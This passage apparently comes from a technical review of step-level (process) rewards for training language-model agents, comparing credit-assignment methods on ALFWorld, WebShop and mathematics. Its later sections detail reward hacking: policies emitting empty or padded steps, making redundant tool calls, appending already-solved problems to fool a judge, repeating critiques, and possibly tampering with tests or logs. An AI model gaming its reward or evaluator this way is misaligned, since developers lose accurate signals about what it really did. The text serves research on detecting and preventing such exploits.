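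GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimisation; Feng et al., 2025) does not use a PRM. It finds states that several attempts at the same task passed through and compares the final results that followed each action taken there. This gives each step its own advantage without any new source of information. In VisualSokoban, iStar clearly did better than GRPO, but GiGPO did not. This is some of the best evidence that a learned step reward can help in a task with irreversible mistakes, though it comes from one small puzzle.

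The third task was SOTOPIA, in which two language models play out a social situation with private goals, and GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how well the agent achieved its goal. The agent's score rose from 7.92 to 8.06 (about 2%) when it talked to itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 (about 7%) when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper reports gains of up to 14% and 48%, but these figures are the point increases, 0.14 and 0.48, multiplied by 100. The 0.14-point gain is about the size of the variation between runs.

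How step rewards are used in training also matters. In a single run of each variant, WebShop success was 76.6% with RLOO alone and 89.1% with iStar. iStar's success rate fell to 81.3% when Liu and colleagues added the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages, and to 82.0% when they scored every token instead of every step. A developer who tried only one of these weaker variants might have concluded that step rewards help little.

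### Asking a general model about each step

The largest reported gains come from DM-PRM, which Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, published in December. They trained no PRM at all. They used Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, and asked it of every step whether the step made progress towards completing the task. The credit for a step is

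(its score − average score of all steps in the group) / standard deviation of the scores

The trainer adds this credit to the usual advantage. In the first round of training on ALFWorld, the average score was 0.15. Picking up an object scored 0.37 on average and looking around scored 0.09. If the standard deviation were 0.2, picking up an object would get a credit of +1.1 and looking around would get −0.3, even in a group where every attempt failed. At that stage, all eight attempts failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop.

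Fan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 150 rounds, with and without this credit, using GRPO, GiGPO and GraphGPO. GraphGPO links the states from different attempts into a graph and scores each step by how close it brings the agent to success.

| Method | ALFWorld, rooms seen in training | ALFWorld, unseen rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with step credit | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
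| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with step credit | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with step credit | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

Compared with GRPO, the credit raised success rates by 23.7 and 29.2 points on ALFWorld and by 13.1 points on WebShop. Each figure is an average over at least two runs, except those for GraphGPO without the credit on ALFWorld, which come from one. The gains are too large to be noise and much larger than those in most earlier work, such as the roughly 6% improvement Setlur and colleagues reported in mathematics.

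However, GiGPO achieved much of this improvement from outcomes alone, gaining 20.0 of the 23.7 points in seen rooms, 22.9 of the 29.2 in unseen rooms, and 7.0 of the 13.1 on WebShop. Adding Fan and colleagues' credit to GiGPO or GraphGPO gained another 2 to 7 points. The credit improved every method they tried, but most of the headline 20-point gain on ALFWorld reflects how little GRPO learns from its data.

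The rest of the advantage may be mainly speed. Fan and colleagues also tested one run of each method after 60 rounds, and the table shows each run's success rate in unseen rooms.

| Method | After 60 rounds | After 150 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 26.4% | 63.7% |
| GiGPO | 36.7% | 86.6% |
| GRPO with step credit | 82.9% | 92.9% |

The lead over GiGPO fell from 46 points to 6, and the lead over GRPO from 57 to 29. We don't know whether GRPO would have caught up with more training. It might not have, because Liu and colleagues found in the iStar experiments that RLOO and GiGPO became less stable with longer training and sometimes got worse, while iStar kept improving.

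Learning faster is valuable in itself when attempts take a lot of time or money. The agents trained with step credit finished their tasks in fewer moves, so a whole ALFWorld run used over a third fewer environment steps than a GRPO run and took less time. Jev's scores cost less than $20 per run.

Three features of DM-PRM make it hard to know how well it would work elsewhere. First, Jev sees how the attempt ended before it scores the steps. On WebShop, the question also includes an instruction to assume that a correct purchase means the agent opened the right product. Jev is therefore partly dividing a known result among the steps. But on ALFWorld, Fan and colleagues found that the kind of step explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did, so the scores there don't just repeat the result.

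Second, the question contains advice about the task. For ALFWorld, Jev is instructed to approve of visiting places the agent hasn't searched and to disapprove of returning to old ones without a reason. Agents trained with DM-PRM then explored new places, while those trained with GRPO and GiGPO kept circling between a few. Choudhury's AgentPRM also improved a great deal when the agent's prompt included a few lines encouraging it to try different strategies. Some of DM-PRM's gain could therefore come from the advice rather than from scoring individual steps. Putting the same advice in the GRPO agent's prompt would test this.

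Third, the method needed changes to work on WebShop. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so Jev gave purchases an average score of 0.08 and searches 0.46. With the ALFWorld formula, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action only with others of the same kind, such as one purchase with another. They also reduced the credit's weight to 0.3 and rewrote the question after pilot runs.

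A bad step reward can be worse than none. Fan and colleagues replaced Jev with a simple rule that approved any valid action that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier step with the same result. After 60 rounds, the agent succeeded in 5.2% of games in unseen rooms, compared with 26.4% for GRPO without step credit. It had learned to examine things and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule but didn't help complete the task.

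### Crediting the facts that an agent finds

Much of a search agent's progress consists of finding facts, so developers can also credit its steps by the facts they find. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), from researchers at Nanjing University and Ant Group, describes an agent that stores each useful fact from its searches. The training program groups facts that mean the same thing and checks whether attempts that found a fact succeeded more often than attempts that didn't.

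If *N* attempts in a group found the fact and *S* of them succeeded, the value of the fact is

(*S* + 0.5) / (*N* + 1) − success rate of the whole group

Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and three of those four, but none of the failed ones, record that a certain director was born in Lyon. The fact's value is 3.5/4 − 0.5 = 0.375. If it is the first fact in the store, a function that limits large values turns this into a reward of about 0.36. The program gives 80% of the reward to the step that recorded the fact and 20% to the search that found it.

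With a 7-billion-parameter model, the agent answered 51.2% of questions correctly across seven test sets. The best competing method scored 48.0%, GiGPO 47.7% and Search-R1 43.2%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the agent beat the best competing method by 1.1 points.

Removing the step rewards cut the 7-billion-parameter agent's score from 51.2% to 40.5%, but this drop probably overstates their value. Without them, the agent scored below Search-R1, which also uses only outcome rewards but has no fact store. The agent has to learn the extra skill of recording facts, and it didn't improve at this during training without step rewards. The step rewards may therefore partly make up for a difficulty that the fact store introduced. The full agent's 8-point lead over Search-R1 is a fairer estimate, though it also includes any benefit from the fact store.

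This method helps less when every attempt fails, because outcomes are its only evidence. The formula then gives every fact a positive value, and the rarest facts get the highest values. If all eight attempts fail, a fact found in one of them gets 0.25, and a fact found in all eight gets 0.06. This might encourage the agent to look in new places, but the values come from the 0.5 in the formula and don't measure whether a fact is useful.

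None of these methods fully protects the agent from misleading scores. The potential-based rewards described earlier are safe because later rewards cancel earlier ones. The paper on the fact-based method describes its reward as potential-based, and so did an earlier version of the iStar paper, *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025). But both methods, like DM-PRM, credit an action only with its own step's score, so later scores never cancel it. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their credit can change which policy training produces.

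### How is a critic different from a PRM?

Reinforcement learning could credit individual steps long before PRMs. PPO, the standard algorithm before GRPO, trains a second model called a *critic* to predict V. The change in the critic's prediction from one step to the next estimates the step's advantage, which is what Setlur et al. and Xi et al. want a PRM to measure.

A critic learns only from the outcomes of the policy being trained. If every attempt fails, it learns to predict failure everywhere, and its scores don't separate good steps from bad ones. A PRM that draws on human labels or a general language model can still separate them. But a critic keeps learning as the policy changes, so it is less likely than a fixed PRM to become outdated.

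A critic's errors also matter less when it serves only as a baseline, because a baseline doesn't favour any action. This is less true when the algorithm also uses the critic's later predictions in place of actual results, as PPO usually does to reduce noise.

Some PRMs are close to being critics. Choudhury's AgentPRM learns only from final results. It differs from a critic mainly in predicting Q instead of V and in staying fixed while the policy trains. iStar's PRM also learns from outcomes and updates with the policy, but it compares whole attempts instead of predicting the chance of success.

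In two comparisons on short agent tasks, PPO, which trains a critic, did no better than GRPO, which doesn't use one. On WebShop, Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent reached 78.2% with PPO and 80.1% with GRPO, a difference within the variation between runs. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, Fan and colleagues list 54.4% for PPO and 66.3% for GRPO, but they took the PPO figure from an earlier paper and ran GRPO themselves. A critic might be more useful in long tasks, because PPO can learn from a single attempt at each task while GRPO needs a group of attempts, but these experiments don't test that.

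### What outcome rewards can do alone

Larger models have improved on realistic tasks without any step rewards. ThinkingBox is a Microsoft test environment for agents that handle business requests in areas such as retail, travel and car insurance. It checks the records an agent leaves in the database and ignores what the agent claims to have done. This is a demanding kind of outcome reward. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduced ThinkingBox, notes that an agent can send the customer an acceptable message while leaving the database unchanged, or make an extra change that breaks company policy.

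In one task in *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a customer wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After 50 rounds of reinforcement learning on other tasks, it did not change the booking in any of 20 attempts. The reward depended only on whether an attempt passed the final check.

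PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that training raised the average success rate across 507 test tasks from 51.7% to 60.8%. The number of tasks the agent completed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, but the number it completed at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446. Training made the agent much more reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes, but didn't extend the range of tasks it could do.

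The choice of training tasks helps to explain both results. Before training, Microsoft's researchers ran the model several times on each candidate task and kept 187 on which it had both succeeded and failed. GRPO learns well from such tasks. If the model solves a task half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will all succeed or all fail. In the first round of DM-PRM's WebShop training, by contrast, every attempt failed in 88% of groups. Nobody has reported adding step rewards to the ThinkingBox training, so we don't know whether they would have helped.

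*MCP-Universe RL* (2026) reports a smaller improvement from the same kind of reward, with success rising from about 48% to 55%. Its agents use tools to place orders, move money or update customer records, and a program checks the final state of each application. Their responses also became five times longer, because they learned to inspect the applications and make more tool calls before changing anything. An agent can therefore learn to gather information first even when the reward depends only on the outcome.

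### When are step rewards likely to help?

The best-supported explanation for the pattern is that step rewards help most when the agent rarely succeeds. DM-PRM had its largest lead early in training, when most groups failed, and outcome rewards worked well in ThinkingBox, where the researchers had removed the tasks that the model always failed. This explanation is also consistent with the arithmetic of GRPO, but none of these experiments varied the success rate while keeping everything else the same. The simplest response to rare success may be to choose easier training tasks, as Microsoft's researchers did, but this requires the developer to have suitable tasks.

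Step rewards may help more in longer tasks, but the evidence for this is less clear. In the fact-based method, they added 14.4 points on questions that need several lookups and 8.0 on simpler ones. On WebShop, DM-PRM's gain over GRPO was more than 20 points when the agent had to select three product options, compared with 13 overall. But harder tasks also have lower success rates, so the larger gains could be due to either task length or those lower rates. Jia and colleagues' theorem allows the disadvantage of seeing only outcomes to grow with the number of steps, but it doesn't establish how much this happens in practice.

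None of the agents trained with step rewards had a very long task. Attempts lasted at most 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, and the fact-finding agent had eight rounds. Developers most want help with credit assignment in much longer tasks, such as software engineering. But judges are less accurate on longer attempts, so the benefit of step rewards could grow or shrink on such tasks.

Step rewards may help the strongest models less than they help small ones. The agents trained with step rewards had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, while the clearest successes of outcome rewards alone involved larger models. A small model has more to learn from a judge that understands the task better than it does. A developer training one of the strongest models may have no such judge, and the model may already succeed often enough to learn from outcomes. The studies can't confirm that step rewards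 help stronger models less, because they also differ in their tasks, methods and amounts of training.

The benchmarks are narrow as well. Each agent with step rewards was trained and tested in the same kind of environment. In the WebShop code that Fan and colleagues and others use, 91% of the validation goals also appear in training. DM-PRM still outperformed GRPO when Fan and colleagues separated the goals properly, so the overlap doesn't explain the gain. But rewarding an agent for searching new rooms, or for buying instead of browsing further, may teach it little about any other task. Even the ThinkingBox results have this problem to some extent. PyTorchKR notes that the announcement calls the test tasks out-of-distribution, while the project's documentation describes them as new tasks from the same business areas.

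## How do policies exploit a process reward model?

Training against a PRM makes highly scored steps more common, whether or not they help with the task. Some policies have learned to write empty steps that the PRM does not mark down. Others have changed how many steps they take to raise the combined score. Agents often do this by making needless tool calls. DeepSeek named reward hacking as a reason for dropping PRMs but described no cases. Other researchers have described cases, and the worst collapses they report occurred in small mathematics models trained on a judge's score alone.

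### How training finds a judge's errors

A PRM learns from an existing policy's attempts, and in similar attempts a step that scores highly is usually good. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes how strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that the PRM's training data barely covered. The score for those outputs depends mostly on surface features that accompanied good work in that data.

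Selecting for high scores also favours steps that the PRM overrates. Suppose a PRM's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. If a policy tries eight equally good kinds of step, the PRM will overrate the highest-scoring one by about 0.14 on average. With 1,000 kinds, that rises to about 0.32. The averaging described earlier doesn't help, because it relied on the judge making a fresh error each time, whereas a trained PRM repeats the same error whenever it scores the same step in the same situation.

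A policy can only learn to exploit an error that it runs into. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with language models that judged final answers to mathematics problems, not steps. Some of these judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. For each such pattern, the researchers calculated its *exposure*:

exposure = responses per update × share of responses with the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

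A pattern's exposure is the number of false rewards to expect from it per update. With 256 responses, a pattern that the policy produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy produces only 0.5% of the time has an exposure of 1.2.

The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that pattern in 6 of the 12 runs, and the policy's habits alone would have identified it in 2. This helps explain why a judge's benchmark score is a poor predictor of how well it will resist exploitation in training. The policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one.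 Fixing individual flaws may not help for long. When Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one pattern, the policy exploited a different pattern each time.

The researchers had to plant these patterns in the policy by fine-tuning it. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and three runs without planting showed no exploitation in 300 updates. The experiments therefore predict which flaw a policy will exploit if it already produces several, but provide little evidence about how often an ordinary policy would find one.

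Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight tries. GRPO's normalisation gives a likely reason. In a group of eight, an accepted response gets an advantage of

√[7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*)]

where *q* is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If a false reward is the only reward in its group, the advantage is about 2.5. If the judge accepts six of the eight responses, it is about 0.5. This is awkward for developers, because step rewards seem to help most when an agent rarely succeeds, and a judge's errors also have the most influence then.

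### How the scoring formula shapes the exploit

A PRM scores individual steps, but many training methods combine those scores into one number for the whole attempt. A policy can exploit the rule for combining them even when the PRM is fairly accurate.

| Attempt | Sum | Product | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five useful steps, each scored 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The same work padded to ten steps, each scored 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
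| One empty step, scored 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Summing the step scores rewards padding, since the ten-step version earns twice as much for the same work, while multiplying them rewards brevity. Taking the minimum is an attractive remedy because harmless padding doesn't change it. But a single empty step on its own scores higher than a full solution under the minimum, the product and the mean. A ten-step solution would have to score 0.999 on every step to match the empty step under the product.

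The mean appears unaffected by padding only because every step in the first two rows has the same score. If a five-step solution has four steps at 0.9 and one serious mistake at 0.1, its mean is 0.74. Adding ten harmless steps at 0.9 would raise the mean to 0.85 without correcting the mistake, while the minimum would stay at 0.1.

Some methods use only the PRM's score for the last step, treating it as an estimate of the chance of success given everything so far. An earlier mistake then matters only if it still affects that score. This gives the policy a strong incentive to end well, or at least to end in a way that usually accompanies success.

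GRPO can turn a tiny difference in score into a large advantage because it normalises rewards within each group. Suppose an attempt's reward is its minimum step score, seven attempts in a group score 0.9, and one empty attempt scores 0.99. The empty attempt gets an advantage of about 2.5, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0.

The version of GRPO that adds up the scores of later steps first subtracts the group's average step score from each, so an extra step raises the total only if it scores above average. The policy can still gain by padding with easy steps that reliably score high. It may also gain by stopping early if the remaining steps are necessary but hard to score well on. The potential-based rewards described earlier avoid the padding problem.

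### A fluent wrong answer and an empty right one

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The only reward was the score from one of two published PRMs. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success, so they used its score for the last step. Qwen's is designed to detect the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

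| PRM | Reward after training | Accuracy | What the policy wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Above 0.8, from about 0.1 | At most 3–4% | Elaborate but wrong solutions |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 | 0% | One opening sentence |

With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps. By then the policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," the empty step from the table above. The sentence contains no mistakes, so the PRM scored it correctly. The reward was flawed because it depended only on the absence of mistakes.

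The Skywork exploit is harder to see. To measure how much of it was style, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy solve problems from the 2025 AIME, then rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain.

The paper attributes the other 57% to content, but accuracy on the training problems hardly changed, so this share isn't evidence of better mathematics. Rephrasing may also have preserved some stylistic features, such as a solution's length or layout. Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered a larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average. If the smaller PRM behaves similarly, training led the policy to write solutions whose scores depended unusually heavily on their wording.

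Tiwari and colleagues also attacked the PRMs directly, by searching for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions when added to them. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the average score for these solutions rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens, mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore", raised the average for eight new solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. With the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the average for new solutions rose by only 0.06.

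The attack failed completely against the Qwen PRM, whose scores went down. The paper suggests that taking the minimum of the step scores protected the PRM, because text that raises one step's score tends to lower another's. Yet within 100 training steps, a policy trained in the ordinary way learned to exploit the same PRM by leaving out the solution, which the attack could not do because it could only add text. A developer who had tested the PRM only against added text would have wrongly concluded that it was robust.

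These runs are close to a worst case. AIME problems are so hard for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that it had little chance of raising its reward by solving more of them. There was also no outcome reward to discourage empty answers. The results show that a PRM's score can become almost worthless as a measure of accuracy, but not how often this happens when the policy can do the task and the developer also rewards success.

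### Changing what counts as a step

A mathematics policy usually sets its own step boundaries. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found in *ScalePRM* that a 7-billion-parameter policy exploited this in opposite directions, depending on the reward formula. Their PRM was a 14-billion-parameter model that judged each step and then the whole solution.

One reward formula gave 60% of the weight to the verdict and 40% to the share of steps that the PRM marked correct. The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. In one example, a problem took 19 steps early in training and 39 later. If the PRM marks one step wrong in each version, the longer one raises the share of correct steps from 94.7% to 97.4% and the reward by only 0.011. But when every attempt in a group gets the same verdict, the rewards differ only because of this share, and GRPO scales up the difference.

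Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, *K*, so that a correct step earned 1/*K*. This might seem to make the number of steps irrelevant, since a fully correct solution always earns a total of 1. But the method then subtracted the average step reward, μ, from every step and divided by the standard deviation, σ. For a fully correct solution, the total credited to the opening step is

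*K* × (1/*K* − μ) / σ = (1 − *K*μ) / σ

If μ is 0.05, a ten-step solution receives 0.5/σ and a one-step solution receives 0.95/σ, so the policy learned to put its entire solution in one step.

The third exploit appeared when the reward depended only on the judge's verdict and the format was unrestricted. The policy attempted the problem, then appended a different problem that it had already solved. The judge assessed the appended problem and gave full marks. Training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on the test problems fell to near zero. An outcome-only version of the judge also failed, but not until about update 400.

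A judge that checks whether reasoning is sound, but not whether it answers the question, will be open to this trick. There is some evidence that the Qwen PRM also has this weakness. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the question and left only the solution, the score it gave fell by just 0.07 on average.

Training on a learned judge alone did not always end in collapse. With restrictions on format, Rahman and colleagues' best policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for a policy rewarded for correct final answers. The judge wrote out its reasoning about each step, was larger than the policy, and assessed solutions to problems that the policy could often solve. But that policy was rewarded with the judge's overall verdict, applied equally to every token, so the result is better evidence for using a learned judge as a reward than for rewarding individual steps.

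### An agent that outgrows its judge

The clearest case of an agent over-optimising a trained PRM is a run by Choudhury on ALFWorld, the household text game. The PRM had learned from 10,000 attempts by the starting policy. At first, the policy's success rate rose along with the PRM's scores. After 400 training steps, the success rate began to fall from 82% and eventually reached 70%, while the PRM's scores on validation data kept rising.

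ALFWorld has two test sets, of 134 and 139 games, so a fall of 12 points would be 16 or 17 games. That is probably too many to be chance, though this was a single run. Choudhury suggests that such failures happen when the policy moves too far from the attempts that the PRM learned from, or when the PRM learned from too few attempts. The paper doesn't identify any particular trick. The policy may have exploited many small errors in the PRM instead of one obvious loophole, and a developer reading its attempts might have found nothing suspicious.

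The scoring formula can't have caused this failure, because the PRM only ranked pairs of responses to the same situation, so the policy had no total score to inflate with extra steps. Ranking responses this way protects against padding, but the PRM can still rank the worse response higher.

Choudhury also tried to detect the problem without measuring success, by training several PRMs on different parts of the data. Ideally, the members of such an *ensemble* make different mistakes, so their scores diverge when the policy starts to exploit one of them. Instead, all the scores rose. The policy may have moved to situations that were rare in all of the data, where the members would have had similar gaps. Measuring success remained the only reliable check, and it takes a lot of resources for an agent.

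### Agents that look busy

Agents can pad an attempt by making more tool calls. The best recent example is in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, where Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to edit film trailers, using tools to inspect footage and sound. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each turn three times. The trainer compared the average with the scores of other attempts at the same turn number, then added the result, with a weight of 0.5, to the usual outcome advantage.

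At first, the step rewards helped the agent use its tools better and look at the footage more often. Later, its reasoning grew excessively long and it made redundant tool calls. Step rewards kept rising while the agent completed fewer tasks and its outcome scores fell. By the end, it scored lower on three of the four task types than an agent trained only on outcomes.

This method doesn't add up scores across turns either, so extra calls earn no credit for earlier steps. A likely explanation is that inspecting the footage again looks reasonable on almost any turn. A judge that scores one turn at a time can give each inspection a good score even when the agent should already have finished. The outcome reward still penalised unfinished work, but its weight was too low to prevent it.

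The exception was the longest type of task, which involved adding sound and transitions to a rough cut. The agent that Zhao and colleagues trained with step rewards scored 0.239 on it, and the one trained on outcomes alone scored 0.201. A step reward can therefore be exploitable and still be better than none, at least where the agent learns little from outcome rewards. However, this is also the only type of task with no programmed check in its outcome score. Another Gemini model judged the results, so the agent trained with step rewards may have learned habits that both models rate highly.

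An agent can make needless tool calls even when the reward involves no judge. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a study of agents that use chemistry tools, tested a reward for *recall*, the share of the reference solution's tool calls that the agent also made. A 7-billion-parameter agent made 98% of the required calls by making 18.3 calls per question, compared with an average of 3.15 in the reference solutions. About half of the agent's calls were repeats, and in 97% of attempts it used up its allowance without giving an answer. The program measured recall correctly, but recall doesn't fall when an agent makes unnecessary calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) identifies the same incentive in rewards for covering the expected tool calls.

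Rewards for searching can have a similar effect. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a model that uses tools to gather evidence before judging long pieces of work. The model searched too much when the researchers rewarded tool use regardless of whether the final judgement was right, and too little when they rewarded only the final judgement. The lack of searching under the final-judgement reward shows why developers keep trying step rewards despite the risk.

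Software agents could game a judge by imitating the steps of careful work without doing the work. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, use a language model to help decide whether an agent has completed each stage of a plan. They warn that if a stage calls for repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, the agent could run the same test command several times instead. They present this as a risk and don't report how often it happened.

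In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to compare two responses to a prompt, write critiques of them and pick the better one. The process reward measured how closely its critiques matched those written by people. An early version measured recall, the share of human critiques that the policy matched, and the policy learned to write far too many critiques. The researchers switched to an F1 score, which also counts precision, the share of the policy's critiques that match a human one. After longer training, the policy began repeating identical critiques. Its responses became very long, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

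Repetition raised the reward even though precision should discourage padding, possibly because the language model that measured similarity counted each copy as a new match. Suppose people made two criticisms, and the policy wrote four critiques, one of which matched. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. If the policy repeats the matching critique five more times, and every copy counts, precision rises to 6/9 and F1 to 0.57. The reward in this method switches from 0 to 1 when F1 passes 0.5, so the copies would earn the reward. The researchers' response fits this explanation, because they instructed the similarity model to check for repeated arguments first.

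### How far do the mathematics results carry over?

The findings about stylistic shortcuts, empty answers, step splitting and appended problems come from mathematics models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Lyu and colleagues studied which flaws a policy finds first using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and judges of final answers. There is less evidence from agents, and most of it concerns needless actions.

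The effect of summing scores carries over best from math to agents, because it doesn't depend on the subject or the size of the model. When step scores are positive, their sum rewards extra turns in a kitchen task just as it rewards extra lines of algebra. How easily the policy can exploit this does change. An agent can't split one action into ten by adding labels, since each turn requires a real command and uses up part of its allowance. It can still open more drawers, run more searches or, if its tools permit, pack several commands into one turn.

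An agent is less likely to collapse into a single empty sentence when its trainer also rewards success, as most of the agent methods described earlier do. The judge can also use the result of each action as evidence, which a mathematics PRM cannot. But agents can still learn to take safe, empty steps. In the DM-PRM study, agents with badly designed step rewards learned to browse a shop instead of buying, or to keep checking their inventory.

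The stylistic exploits probably carry over wherever a judge reads the agent's own commentary. False claims of success are a particular concern because judges already accept some of them, and an agent can make them in its ordinary progress reports without having to discover a strange string of symbols. A mistaken report could therefore earn a false reward early in training.

An agent can also change the evidence that its judge sees, which a mathematics model cannot do. The reward-hacking survey by Wang and colleagues lists rewriting tests and interfering with logs as examples. None of the step-reward experiments described here tested for such tampering. The agents that over-optimised their step rewards on ALFWorld and in video editing had only 3 billion and 9 billion parameters, and a more capable agent might find exploits that are much harder to spot than a repeated tool call.

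## How can step rewards be used without being exploited?

The methods that best resist exploitation base the training reward on a check of the finished attempt, and use step judgements only to decide where the agent should explore or which steps to examine. Other methods keep step scores in the reward but limit how much the policy can gain from them, which tends to delay exploitation rather than prevent it. Outcome-based rewards usually require more rollouts, and they work only as well as the outcome check.

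### Limiting how far the policy moves

The usual safeguard against a policy drifting away from the PRM's training data is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how much two policies differ in the probabilities they give to actions. In Choudhury's AgentPRM, the policy maximises

average PRM score − β × KL divergence from the previous round's policy

Suppose two actions are equally good, but the PRM scores one of them 0.3 too high. Under this objective, the best policy multiplies the odds of choosing that action by exp(0.3/β), which is about 1.8 if β is 0.5 and about 20 if β is 0.1. The penalty limits real improvements just as much, so a β large enough to contain the PRM's errors also slows learning.

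The penalty applies to each round separately, so the policy can drift further every time. If the same error persisted for three rounds with β = 0.5, the odds would rise about sixfold. Choudhury therefore retrains the PRM each round on the new policy's attempts, which include the steps the old PRM overrated. Within a round, the success rate levelled off as the policy over-optimised the PRM, but retraining allowed further gains.

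The penalty adds little computation, but retraining the reward model takes thousands of new attempts per round. Retraining also changes what the policy is trained to maximize. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which studies reward models trained to give low scores to the policy's outputs, notes that a changing reward model makes it harder for training to converge.

### Limiting what steps can earn

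*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) proposed two ways to limit the reward a policy can gain by adding unnecessary steps. *Clip* caps step scores. *Delta* replaces them with the differences between adjacent steps' scores, so the intermediate scores cancel when summed, much as in potential-based shaping.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, instead base credit on the lowest-scoring step. That step and every earlier one receive its score as credit, and later steps receive zero. The table applies both rules to a made-up solution, before the training method subtracts a baseline.

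| Step | PRM score | Credit from summing later scores | Credit from the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 (builds on step 3) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

With the sum, even the wrong step gets positive credit, because the PRM liked what followed.

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a PRM as the only reward. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the worst-step rule, accuracy reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from rewarding checked final answers.

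The worst-step rule also failed eventually. At training step 270, the PRM's reward rose while accuracy fell sharply. The policy had learned to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you.", or nothing. The PRM scored these highly because its score at each point depends only on the preceding text, so the lack of a solution afterwards couldn't lower it. All of these runs included a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001).

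The rule requires almost no extra computation, but it may work poorly for agents. If a web agent clicks the wrong button and then goes back, the click lowers the credit for every sensible step before it, and going back earns no credit. Cheng and colleagues tested the rule only in mathematics.

They also found that training stayed stable when about 800 of the 8,000 training problems had a known answer. Average accuracy reached 53.3%, four points higher than with the PRM alone, but almost all of that gain came from AMC23, a test with 40 problems. The average on the other four tests rose by only 0.6 points, so the stability is better evidence than the accuracy that the known answers helped.

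In another run with this mixture, the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM's scores. The policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving no reward to solutions that a program flagged as repetitive didn't help much, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the program didn't detect.

### Adding a reference policy

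Choudhury also tried to make a noisy PRM safer by adding information from an existing policy. This reference policy succeeded about 65% of the time on ALFWorld, and the agent started by imitating it. The PRM learned from only 10,000 attempts. In an ordinary run, the agent's success rate fell from 64% to 32% before recovering, which Choudhury attributes to noise in the PRM. In a second run, the PRM's target for each step was

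0.5 × Q^π(*s*,*a*) + 0.5 × A^μ(*s*,*a*)

where π is the current policy and μ is the reference policy. The success rate then rose steadily to 82% over 700 training steps.

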